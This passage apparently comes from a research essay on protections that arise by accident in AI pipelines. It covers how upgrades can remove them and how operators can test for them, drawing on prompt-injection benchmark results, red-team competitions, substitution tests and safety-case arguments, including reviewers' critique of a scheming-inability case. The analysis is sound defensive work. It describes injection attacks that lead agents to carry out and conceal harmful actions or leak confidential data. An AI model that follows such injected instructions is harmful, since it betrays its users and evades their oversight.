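With no added defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at level 0 on the severity scale in all 50 of its runs, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in 25 runs each. The older and weaker GPT-4o mini was compromised in 48% of 50 runs by the usual yes-or-no measure, but 35 of the 50 (70%) included a harmful action, and in 30 of those the worst action was at level 4. An attack that falls short of its full goal can still do damage, so a low completion rate may overstate how much an agent's incompetence protects people.

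The scale also revealed problems with two defences for GPT-4o mini. Removing dangerous tools, including email, reduced the yes-or-no success rate from 40% to zero, but in one of the 55 runs the agent still reached the attacker by sending a calendar invitation. The other defence labelled untrusted text and lowered the success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs at levels 5 and 6 rose from one to three. Those counts are too small to show that the defence made severe harm more likely.

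Owiredu-Ashley attributes the three models' resistance to safety training rather than capability, because the small, cheap Haiku did as well as the two larger models. That is plausible, but the models differ from GPT-4o mini in age and ability as well as training. The test also used only one type of attack, which developers may have trained against. With zero harmful runs out of 25, the true rate could still be as high as about 11%.

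*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of attacks and models. In its 570 cases, agents use simulated tools to carry out tasks with many steps. Some users are honest but vague or mistaken, while others try to steer the agent towards harm. A language model judged whether the agent stayed safe throughout the task. Its verdict matched that of two human annotators in 202 of the 210 sampled cases where the annotators agreed with each other.

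Models that followed instructions better were generally safer. The trend is clearest when a developer's older models are set beside its newer ones.

| Models, older to newer | Safe with honest users | Safe with malicious users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4 Sonnet, 4.5 Sonnet | 31%, 35%, 59% | 39%, 69%, 96% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 38%, 50% | 31%, 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 28%, 55% | 9%, 66% |

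Increasing model size alone had much less effect. With malicious users, Llama 3.1 was safe 2.8% of the time at 8 billion parameters and 5.1% at 70 billion, while Qwen3 was safe 3.7% of the time at 8 billion and 3.6% at 32 billion. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached only 5.8%. The improvement therefore seems to come from something certain developers changed between versions, most likely safety training.

LPS-Bench cannot show whether those upgrades also removed accidental protections, because Chen and colleagues exclude runs that failed for technical reasons unless the agent had already done something unsafe. A weak agent therefore gets no credit for failing before it does harm. This makes the score a better measure of willingness to act unsafely, but it doesn't measure how much harm each model would do in practice.

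*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition run by Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI security. The attackers could adapt, and 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. A successful attack had to make an agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, hide this from the user. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and capability was only weakly related to resistance. Successful attacks kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace against every model, so even Claude Opus 4.5 was not safe from persistent attackers.

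### When to expect more harm and when to expect less

An upgrade makes an executor less harmful only if willingness falls by a larger factor than understanding and skill together rise. Suppose understanding stays the same. If the old version succeeded in 5% of its attempts, a new one could succeed up to 20 times as often, so willingness might have to fall by 95% to offset the gain in skill. A 10% fall would be enough if the old version already succeeded in 90% of its attempts.

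Replacing a component is therefore likely to increase harm when the old one was clumsy, the attack is difficult, and the developer has not trained the new one to refuse in that setting. The robot arm setup met all three conditions. GPT-6 Astra failed at half the malicious users' requests at low effort, and it refused none of them at any effort level.

When an attack adds little work to the agent's task, the result depends mainly on the model's training. This may be why capability was such a poor predictor of safety in the Gray Swan competition, where the harmful actions resembled what the agent was already doing. A newer model from a developer that trains against such attacks will probably be safer, as in LPS-Bench. But that training may not carry over to new settings or prevent other kinds of mistakes. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was safe in 96% of the cases with malicious users, but in only 6% of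 those where an honest user left out important details and the agent had to avoid guessing.

A series of upgrades can also increase harm before reducing it, because models can become more skilled before they become better at resisting attacks. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests of terminal agents, attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time against GPT-5 Nano, 26.3% against the larger GPT-5 and 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4. GPT-5 often mistook the injected instruction for a necessary part of the user's task, which it still completed in 94.3% of the attacked runs. In RedTeamCUA, attack success against Claude agents rose and fell in the same way. An operator who adopts every new version may therefore go through a period of higher risk that skipping a version might have avoided.

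A better guard should reduce harm if nothing else changes, but operators often move a whole pipeline to a new model at once. Nöther and colleagues added a guard that read the messages between agents and stopped the run if it detected hostile behaviour. It cut successful attacks by 63% in teams built on Mistral's model and by 55% with Llama 70B, but by only 27% with GPT-4.1. The hostile agent also ran on GPT-4.1 in that last case, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4.1 is a poor guard. Still, an operator who upgrades every component together can't count on the better guard to make up for the better executor.

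## How can an operator find protections that nobody designed?

An operator can find accidental protections by working out why attacks failed, which takes more effort than counting how many succeeded. The work has six steps:

1. Draw the pipeline.
2. Run known kinds of misuse through it, using published test collections.
3. Record the stage at which each attempt stops.
4. Label each stop as a refusal, another designed safeguard, or a failure to understand or act.
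5. Confirm the cause of the failures with further tests.
6. Write the confirmed protections down in a register.

The system diagram should include limits as well as models. The 30-second limit on some speech encoders and the missing memory in GPT-4o's WASP harness both stopped attacks, and neither would appear in a diagram of the models alone.

### Where each attempt stopped

The operator can find where the pipeline stopped harmful content by saving each component's inputs and outputs and looking for the first point where the content disappeared. A designed safeguard can hide an accidental protection later in the pipeline. If the prompt filter blocks a request, for example, the operator doesn't learn whether the encoder would have understood it. The operator should therefore repeat blocked requests in an isolated copy of the pipeline with the safeguards switched off.

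An operator can't always tell from a transcript whether an agent caused damage. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 212 risky programming tasks and uses programs to check files, databases and server logs for actual damage. In one run, an agent noticed that a program it was supposed to use behaved suspiciously. It tried the program on copied files in a folder it called a sandbox, rejected it and finished the job another way. The program had already written ten junk files into the real workspace, even though the agent's actions looked like a successful defence.

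The operator also needs to record at which step an agent refused. In tests of agents that operate phones, *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) found that an agent may start on a harmful task and refuse only partway through. A tester who checks only the first step will miss those refusals, and one who checks only the outcome can't tell whether the agent recognised the original instruction as harmful.

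In *SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025), human judges read two web agents' attempts at 150 harmful tasks and sorted the attempts into four groups. An operator could use the same labels.

| Agent | Refused at once | Refused later | Tried and failed | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.8% | 45.1% | 29.9% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.0% | 0.7% | 77.1% | 22.2% |

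Qwen left more than three quarters of the harmful tasks unfinished, and in 99% of those cases it had tried and failed, compared with about a third for Claude. An operator should look for accidental protections among these failed attempts, although some may have failed for other reasons, such as a page that did not load.

### Does the component fail at harmless work too?

Matched harmless tasks are the easier way to confirm a cause. Tur and colleagues wrote one for each of SafeArena's 250 harmful tasks. In one pair, the agent has to send a shop owner either a blackmail message or a thank-you note through the same contact form. An agent that can't operate the form will fail at both.

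| Harmful task | Matched harmless task | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Inability |
| Fails | Succeeds | A refusal or another designed safeguard |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | No effective protection |
| Succeeds | Fails | A badly matched pair, or chance |

The results for Llama 3.2 90B show why it helps to pair each harmful task with a harmless one. Llama refused only 11.4% of the harmful tasks, but it struggled with harmless tasks as well. Tur and colleagues therefore did a separate comparison using only pairs in which an agent had completed the harmless task. In those pairs, Llama was about as dangerous as GPT-4o. It completed the harmful task in 66.0% of them, compared with 68.3% for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o refused nearly three times as often overall.

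Feng and colleagues apply a stricter rule, scoring an agent's safety on a task only if the agent completes the harmless version in all four attempts. They count the agent as unsafe on that task if it does harm in any of four attempts at the risky version. The small model Qwen3.5-4B, in a simple harness, qualified on 132 of the 212 tasks and did harm on 97.7% of those. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code qualified on 195 and did harm on 20.9% of those.

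Feng and colleagues leave out the other tasks to measure safety separately from ability. An operator looking for accidental protections needs those excluded tasks, 80 for the Qwen agent and 17 for the Claude agent. Not all of them will reveal a protection. An agent that fails the harmless version once in four attempts can probably do the harmful one some of the time, and an agent may also fail a harmless task because it wrongly refuses it. Feng and colleagues' checks do not distinguish refusal from inability, so someone has to read the runs.

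The harmless task also has to be difficult in the same way as the harmful one. If the harmful request is an allusion or is in Chinese, the harmless one should be too.

### What happens when a competent part takes its place?

A component's inability may make no difference to safety, because a later guard might stop the same requests anyway. To find out, the operator needs to run a substitution test, which means replacing one component with a more competent model, a person or a script and measuring whether the pipeline then does more harm.

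The method comes from research on system quality that did not consider attackers. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) wanted to know which component of an AI system was most worth improving. Earlier researchers had replaced whole components with people to see how much each component's mistakes mattered. Nushi and colleagues instead had people correct a component's output, which simulated a better component without building one.

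Their system wrote captions for photographs. A detector listed words for what it found in the picture, and a language model that never saw the picture turned the words into 500 possible captions. A reranker then compared the captions with the picture and chose one. For 1,000 photographs, paid online workers added and removed words on the detector's lists, marked captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and picked the best of the reranker's top ten. The researchers put each correction back into the pipeline, ran the remaining components and asked workers to judge the final captions.

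| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers expected improvements to the detector to help most, but corrections to the reranker helped more. A full round of corrections and judgements cost $1,850.

Some corrections made the captions worse. In a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed that word, the language model treated a bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person, which was less accurate than the original. Correcting only the words for activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. That drop is seven photographs in 1,000 and could be chance, but it may also have happened because the language model often could not build a sensible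 sentence around the right activity, as in "A woman holding an office".

To look for accidental protections, an operator would measure harm instead of satisfaction. Let H be the pipeline's rate of harm, and H_i the rate after a competent substitute takes the place of component i. The protection that the component's incompetence provides is then

protection_i = H_i − H

Liao and colleagues use a substitute of this kind in RedTeamCUA. Scripted steps take agents straight to the page with the injection, because an agent that never finds the page hasn't shown that it would resist the attack. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) uses a similar method in authorised security testing. When an agent fails at the first stage, the researchers give it the correct answer so that they can measure its ability at the next stage.

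The substitute should add only the missing skill. Liao and colleagues' script handled the navigation and left every later decision to the agent. If the script had replaced the whole agent, it would also have removed the agent's refusals, and any increase in harm could have come from either the better navigation or the loss of those refusals.

A component may provide protection even when the difference is zero. Suppose an encoder can't read Chinese and the generator can't draw a certain offensive gesture. A Chinese request for the gesture will produce it only if the operator replaces both components, so replacing either one alone makes no difference. Nushi and colleagues recommend trying combinations of corrections for a similar reason. They also suggest applying only some of the corrections, because a person may do the job far better than any new version of the component. A safety test with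 a human substitute may therefore overstate how much harm the next upgrade will cause.

### Would an engineer count it as protection?

Chemical engineers decide which safety measures to count by using the rules of layer of protection analysis, a method that chemical companies developed in the 1990s. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, set out the method for the industry in *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001). *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance from 2009 that followed the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, states the rules clearly. A protection layer has to be effective, independent and auditable.

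To be effective, a layer needs a way to detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. An encoder that can't read Chinese can do none of these, and it spoils harmless requests along with harmful ones. But this test may be too strict, because CCPS's book also lists dikes and blast walls among a plant's protections, and a wall detects nothing. Like a wall, the encoder stops certain things without recognising them, and it works only against some dangers. According to the British guidance, a wall around a fuel tank can contain a spill but can't prevent a vapour cloud.

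The independence requirement is harder to meet. A layer must not share a component with another layer or with whatever starts the accident, and it must work without help from other layers. The encoder's protection works only if no earlier component translates the request, so a change to the rewriter can remove it. The user who starts the accident also chooses the language, and can avoid the protection by choosing one the encoder understands.

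A layer is auditable if people can keep checking its performance. The guidance requires answers to four questions: how the layer's performance could degrade, what to check, how often, and how to confirm that the checks are thorough. Nobody can answer these about a protection they don't know exists. Even for known layers, companies often leave auditability until someone has to carry out an audit, according to *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals*, a conference paper on independent protection layers (IPLs). They normally settle effectiveness and independence earlier, during the analysis.

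The guidance also covers something very close to an accidental protection. Workers who fill fuel tanks may set their own alarms to warn them that a transfer is nearly finished. These alarms are useful, but the guidance doesn't count them as a layer, because nobody designs or manages them to the required safety standard and they depend on the same worker who has to stop the transfer. It also warns companies to find out where workers have come to rely on such aids, because they may otherwise overestimate how reliable their workers are. An operator has the same reason to list accidental protections, even though they don't qualify as layers.

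### One entry in the register

Here is an entry, with invented results, for an invented image service whose text encoder cannot read Chinese. A review trigger is a measurable event after which the operator may not rely on the protection until someone retests it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component and version | Text encoder, version 3.1 |
| Missing skill | Cannot interpret requests in Chinese |
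| Harms blocked | Hateful, sexual and violent pictures requested in Chinese |
| Harms not blocked | The same pictures requested in English |
| Evidence of inability | Of 100 harmless requests, the service drew 91 correctly in English and 3 in Chinese |
| Evidence of protection | Of 300 harmful Chinese requests that passed the prompt filter, none produced a harmful picture. With a human translator placed just before the encoder, 75 did, and the image checker missed 24 of them |
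| Owner | The engineer who approves changes to the encoder |
| Review triggers | A new encoder version; a rewriter that starts to translate; more than 10 of the 100 harmless Chinese requests drawn correctly |

Nushi and colleagues' method requires outputs that people can read, but this text encoder produces long lists of numbers that nobody can correct by hand. The operator can instead use a translator to supply the missing skill by changing the encoder's input.

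The translator should also come after the prompt filter, because a new encoder that could process Chinese would receive requests that the filter had checked in Chinese. If the translator came first, the filter would check English text, which it may handle better, and the test would underestimate the harm. In SafeGen-Bench, for example, the text guard did far worse on self-harm prompts in Chinese.

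In this example, the encoder's incompetence protects users from 24 harmful pictures per 300 requests, or 8%, since the image checker would catch the other 51. Without the translator, 300 attempts produced no harmful pictures, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

The operator can also run the harmless Chinese requests every week as an alarm, which takes little effort and involves no harmful material. If the service starts to draw them correctly, the protection has probably gone. This check also catches unannounced changes. CCPS now lists management of change among the core attributes of a protection layer, alongside independence and auditability. Because an upgrade can remove the protection, the entry's owner should be someone who can delay one.

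Some of this evidence exists for real models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored zero in Chinese on translations of English prompts that had produced harmful pictures, so the comparison works like a substitution test. But Leng and colleagues ran their matched harmless prompts only in English, so an operator would still have to run harmless prompts in Chinese before relying on the result.

### What the procedure can miss

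Published test collections contain only attacks that somebody has thought of, and the logs won't contain failed attempts at a kind of misuse that nobody has tried. An operator can find some of the protections these sources miss by giving the pipeline ordinary tasks in many languages, with long documents or with speech. For each task the pipeline fails, the operator can work out what a malicious user could do if it gained the missing skill.

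Operators can't inspect the separate stages of a closed model. Leng and colleagues also tested DALL·E 2, which OpenAI offered only through its own service. Its unsafe score on the long English sentences was 0.010, close to Stable Diffusion's zero in Chinese, but Leng and colleagues attribute the low score largely to the service's filters, which rejected many requests before the model drew anything. An operator who rents such a model can still run matched harmless tasks, which would help here because a good filter lets harmless requests through. But the operator can't replace the encoder or see what it received, and so may never learn which component prevented the unsafe output.

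A single stop can also have several causes. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts agents' refusals by the reason given: the request is harmful, the agent lacks the necessary tools, both, or no reason at all. When an agent gives both reasons, recording only the refusal in the register leaves out the accidental part, while recording only the missing tools makes the protection look more fragile than it is. The stated reason may not be the real one, which the operator can test by supplying the tools and repeating the request several times. A missing tool does not always add protection, since the models in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* refused more often once they had the right tools.

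## Can the loss of a protection be predicted before an upgrade?

Operators can often predict that an upgrade will end an accidental protection, because they can use harmless tasks to test whether the new component has the skill the old one lacked. The amount of harm that will follow is much harder to predict, because it also depends on how readily the new component complies with an attack.

### A forecast from two numbers

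For an injection attack, the stage-by-stage formula has only two factors:

attack success rate = hijack rate × completion rate

In WASP, o1 had a hijack rate of 85.7% and a completion rate of about 19%, which gave an attack success rate of 16.7%. If the operator of such an agent switched to a model that was hijacked just as often but completed 90% of the attacks it started, the attack success rate would rise to 0.857 × 0.90, or about 77%. The hijack rate would have to fall to 0.167 ÷ 0.90, or about 19%, to keep the attack success rate at 16.7%.

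This is an illustration, not a prediction about any real model. It assumes that attackers keep using the same attacks, that the new model completes hard and easy attacks equally often, and that nothing else in the pipeline changes. The 90% is invented but realistic for a capable agent. In the 50 cases that Liao and colleagues examined by hand, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 25 of the 32 attacks it attempted, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 38 of 39.

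The table shows the forecast attack success rate for other values.

| New completion rate | Hijack rate stays at 86% | Hijack rate falls to 50% | Hijack rate falls to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 25% | 10% |
| 70% | 60% | 35% | 14% |
| 90% | 77% | 45% | 18% |

The operator can roughly estimate the new completion rate by running harmless tasks. Only attacks on the new model can show its hijack rate, so the forecast is a wide range until someone runs them.

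### Early signs

The most useful early sign is the new component's score on matched harmless tasks. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) gave agents browser tasks of four to twelve actions. GPT-4o completed none of them because it kept clicking the same spot without typing anything or switching tabs. GPT-5.4 completed all the harmless tasks in a separate round of tests. An operator replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 would have known from these results, without running any attacks, that the agent's inability to complete tasks no longer provided protection.

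*ToolHazard* (2026) found a similar link between ability and risk. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest success rate on harmless tasks and was also the most vulnerable to injected instructions. The small Qwen3-4B was less affected because it followed instructions poorly.

However, a high harmless score does not mean that attacks will succeed. In Saban's main count, all 140 multi-step attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 also withstood all 20 attacks in a smaller test, but it completed the user's task in only one of those runs, so this is weak evidence about how a more skilled successor would behave.

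Other signs are available before testing, because developers usually publish which languages a model supports and the longest input it accepts. If the new version of an image model supports Chinese, any protection that came from not understanding Chinese is at risk. A longer input limit could also remove protections like the one in the DTap legal tests, where a model with a short limit missed the injected text.

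Changes in input format are harder to interpret. When Liao and colleagues gave agents a structured text description of the screen along with the screenshot, attack success fell from 66.2% to 54.2% for GPT-4o and from 31.2% to 16.4% for the computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers suspect that the text made injections easier to recognise. But the agents also completed fewer tasks, so some of the drop may have come from reduced ability. An operator who removes the description because a new model reads screenshots well could lose both kinds of protection.

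If an upgrade lets an agent send several tool calls in one batch, the agent may finish an attack before it refuses. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* reports that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits often carried out harmful actions and refused only afterwards, probably because they batched their calls.

### Turning a score into a trigger

A review trigger needs a number, and the invented register entry for the image service shows where one can come from. The service drew 91 of 100 harmless requests correctly in English and 3 in Chinese. With a translator supplying the missing skill, 8% of the harmful Chinese requests would have put a harmful picture in front of a user. Suppose that the translator raised the service's understanding of Chinese to the English level, and that harm grows in proportion to understanding. Then:

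harm rate ≈ 8% × (share of harmless Chinese requests drawn correctly ÷ 91%)

If the operator will tolerate a harm rate of 1%, the share of pictures drawn correctly must stay below 91% ÷ 8, or about 11%. Rounding down gives the entry's trigger of more than 10 correct pictures out of 100.

The operator should also check how often the test would give a wrong result by chance. If the true share is still 3%, a test with 100 fresh requests will set off the trigger about once in 4,700 runs. If the share has risen to 15%, one test will miss the change about one time in ten, and a second test a week later will probably catch it.

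The weakest assumption is that harm grows in proportion to understanding. A new encoder might learn common Chinese insults before it learns to describe a market scene, so the harmless score would rise later than the danger. An operator who suspects this should include bluntly and simply worded requests in the harmless set, or choose a lower trigger.

A weekly test also works only if the skill grows slowly enough to catch. The score on Saban's harmless tasks was zero for GPT-4o and 100% for GPT-5.4, so an operator who switched directly from one to the other would have seen no intermediate score as a warning. Operators therefore also need to test the new version before it replaces the old one.

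Engineers of autonomous vehicles already work with triggers of this kind. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that the safety standard UL 4600 requires them to use safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a safety claim may no longer be true. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) links each indicator to the claims, assumptions and barriers it bears on, so an engineer can see from a bad reading which part of the safety argument is in doubt. AI developers have similar triggers for severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies contain capability thresholds.

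### "The robber is an infant"

Some developers have deliberately relied on a model's inability to do harm when arguing that it is safe to release. This reasoning belongs in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers in safety-critical industries keep them up to date throughout a system's life.

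*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gave the standard account of inability arguments for AI. It compares the AI to a robber who might steal a diamond. One reason to feel safe is that the robber is an infant, who could not steal the diamond even if it were unguarded. The analogy also shows the argument's weakness, because the infant will grow up and may then be able to steal the diamond.

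To make the argument, a developer asks a team of testers to list ways that people, or the AI itself, could use the system to cause a catastrophe. The testers design safe proxy tasks that a system would have to be able to do before it could carry out any of those plans. The developer then trains the system on human demonstrations of the tasks, in case it has abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out. If the system still fails, the developer must show that it will keep failing throughout the deployment window, the period the safety case covers. Extending that period requires a new assessment.

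Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, which testers can measure by giving the system easier versions of the dangerous task. A system that fails even the easy versions is further from being dangerous than one that fails only the hardest. They consider the argument that a system is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities potentially strong for today's weaker systems, but they think it scales poorly, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of those abilities.

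An accidental protection supports a much narrower claim than the inability argument, which has to hold even if the developer published the system and removed every restriction. The protection may hold only in one pipeline. An operator can still use the proxy tasks and the margin of safety by giving a new component harmless tasks of increasing difficulty and seeing how close it comes to the missing skill.

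Even a well-run test can miss an ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can show a model has at least a certain level of skill, but cannot establish an upper limit. A model can also gain an ability without an upgrade by the operator. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) improved an agent's hacking performance by 40% with eight hours of graphics-processor time, for less than $36. An outsider could not retrain a component inside someone else's service this way, but could retrain an openly available copy of the same model.

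### DeepMind's case and its reviewers

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. To do so, the model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and enough awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested that it lacked at least one of these.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers doubted that severe harm requires as much stealth as the safety case assumes. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software update sent millions of orders to the market within 45 minutes, although nobody had hidden anything. The reviewers also considered the test results weak evidence of what the model could do in actual use, though better evidence of what it could do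 on the tasks DeepMind had designed.

The reviewers' objection about time applies to any operator who relies on a component's incompetence. The safety argument depended on the models lacking certain skills, many of which DeepMind was working to add because they also make a product more useful. The reviewers therefore wanted the safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it, as a review trigger does for an accidental protection.

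*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a fictional robot maker's decision about using an AI coding agent. One of its challenges to the company's safety case is that the agent may become more capable during the period a claim covers. The paper also notes that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component, but that developers do not currently provide one. Operators must therefore find out for themselves which inabilities a new model has lost.

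People still confuse inability with refusal in safety arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) illustrates its category for limits inside the model with an example that combines the claim that a system "is not capable of causing serious harm" with training that makes it refuse. A forecast has to treat the two separately, because an upgrade that adds skill will weaken any protection that comes from inability but may strengthen protection that comes from refusal.

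### Why the multiplication can mislead

The two-factor forecast is based on the assumption that the hijack rate and the completion rate can each change without the other. WASP contains a small test of this. Evtimov and colleagues reran o1 with the description of its browser tools in a different part of the prompt, and the hijack rate fell from 85.7% to 58.3%. If the completion rate had stayed at 19%, the attack success rate would have fallen to about 11%. It fell only to 15.5%, or 13 completed attacks instead of 14.

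One of the two forms of injection accounts for much of the discrepancy. Hijacks with that form fell from 41 of 42 cases to 24, yet the agent completed four attacks each time. The change apparently prevented mostly hijacks that would not have led to a completed attack anyway. The counts are small and an agent's behaviour varies between runs, but an operator should not assume that halving the hijack rate will halve the harm.

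The rest of the pipeline can change the hijack rate too. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, honest instructions led to harm because of what the agent encountered while following them. The attack success rate against Claude 4.5 Sonnet was 73.0% when it worked alone and 92.7% in a multi-agent system, where dividing the work hid the harmful purpose.

A model's willingness to follow malicious instructions can also change abruptly. In Anthropic's browser tests, which Saban cites, attack success fell from 49.36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6, so a forecast that assumed a constant hijack rate would have been badly wrong. But the improvement did not carry over to every setting. When Saban tested Sonnet 4.6 as a coding agent, with malicious instructions in files that teach agents new skills, the most effective method succeeded in all 40 attempts, and the average across methods was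 33.3%.

An average over many attacks can hide differences of this kind. *Adaptive Adversaries (2026)* compared models in a range of scenarios against attackers that adjusted their approach. Overall, attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a switch from Gemini to Claude looks like an improvement. In a larger repeat of two scenarios, the results pointed in opposite directions:

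| Scenario | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a secret | 30 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Resisting a false claim of authority | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 26 of 60 |

For an operator whose agent holds passwords, the switch would have raised the attack success rate from 5% to 50%. To forecast such a change, an operator needs a hijack rate for the kind of attack that threatens their own pipeline.

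Finally, attackers respond to upgrades. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested three standard attacks on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none succeeded more than 5% of the time. Attacks adapted to the scenario succeeded slightly more often, 2.1% to 5.6% of the time. These low rates depend on how much effort goes into the attack. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), groups of AI agents that shared notes as they searched found injections that worked even on the most robust models tested.

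### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2024, Miao and colleagues predicted that video generators would become riskier as they improved. The later SafeGen-Bench results fit the prediction, but they come from different generators of about the same age rather than successive versions of one generator.

Evtimov and colleagues warned in 2025 that hijacking might become more effective as web agents improved, unless developers added proper protections. Recent models instead resist WASP's original attacks. Strengthened versions still succeeded 17% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4, about as often as the originals did against o1.

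Liao and colleagues made a similar conditional forecast. They also warned that more capable agents might succeed at the information thefts that the agents they tested had mostly failed at. Claude Sonnet 5 has since emailed a confidential report to an impostor, but sending an email is much easier than most of those thefts.

Safety-case researchers made good predictions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected the first safety cases to rely on models' inability to cause serious harm, and later ones to need other arguments. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) then set out an inability argument for cyberattacks, and DeepMind's case followed in 2025. A forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, describes the shift from inability to safeguards, though it calls at least one company's security claims "very implausible".

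Most of the benchmark forecasts gave no numbers or dates, and a warning that risk "could" rise unless defences improve is compatible with almost any result. A numerical forecast is easier to check. For example, 25 of the 50 attacks that Liao and colleagues selected succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 22 others failed because the model was unable to complete them. Someone who assumed that better agents would complete those 22 as well would have forecast an attack success rate of 94%.

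| Later agent | Actual attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% |

The forecast would have looked too pessimistic at first, nearly right for Opus 4.5, and wrong by 44 percentage points one version later. It was correct about skill but didn't account for how much better the agents would become at detecting injections.

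## How should the whole pipeline be tested when one part changes?

Harmless tasks show what a new component can do, but not whether it will resist an attack. An operator therefore has to attack the upgraded pipeline before releasing it. The test should run from the point where a user or attacker can enter input to the final effect, such as the picture a user sees or the state of an account after an agent has finished. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026), which studies a pipeline that detects malicious programs, argues that testing the parts separately doesn't show how robust the whole system is.

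### Before and after the change

The operator runs the same attacks and matched harmless tasks through the old and new pipelines and logs every stage of each run. The log matters even if the attack success rate doesn't change. Here is an invented example with 100 attacks on an agent that has to pass a permission check before it acts:

| Outcome | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent got lost | 90 | 5 |
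| Permission check blocked the action | 8 | 93 |
| Attack succeeded | 2 | 2 |

The rate is 2% both times, but the old pipeline relied mostly on the agent's incompetence and the new one relies almost entirely on the permission check. If someone later loosens the check, far more attacks will get through than before the upgrade.

Reading the logs also reveals successes achieved in unexpected ways. When NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed transcripts of its own tests, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a security exercise by finding the answer online. From the score alone, NIST would have credited the model with skill it had not shown.

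Each run should start from the same state, because memories or files left over from a failed attack may affect the next one. *HAVE* (2026), a system for testing whether software can be exploited, restores a saved copy of the machine before every trial. Even then, results vary by chance. In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the same 60 attacks three times against an unchanged agent and counted 25, 25 and 29 successes. A rise of four successes after an upgrade would therefore be weak evidence that the upgrade had any effect.

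### Two changes at once

Operators often replace a model and the software around it in the same release. To separate the effects, they can test all four combinations of old and new. Suppose that a web agent gets a better model and a harness that remembers earlier pages, and that attacks succeed at these invented rates:

| | Old harness, no memory | New harness, with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 3% |
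| New model | 4% | 20% |

The new model alone adds two percentage points, and the new harness alone adds one. If the effects simply added up, making both changes would give 5%. The other 15 points are an interaction, which is harm that appears only when both changes are present. Writing H for the rate of harm, with the model first and the harness second:

interaction = H(new, new) − H(new, old) − H(old, new) + H(old, old) = 20 − 4 − 3 + 2 = 15 points

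In this example, the old model's mistakes and the old harness's failure to retain information could each stop most attacks on their own. If two teams each tested their upgrade with the other's old version, both would report a small increase in successful attacks. A before-and-after test of both upgrades together would catch the jump from 2% to 20%, but it wouldn't show that undoing either one would remove most of the harm.

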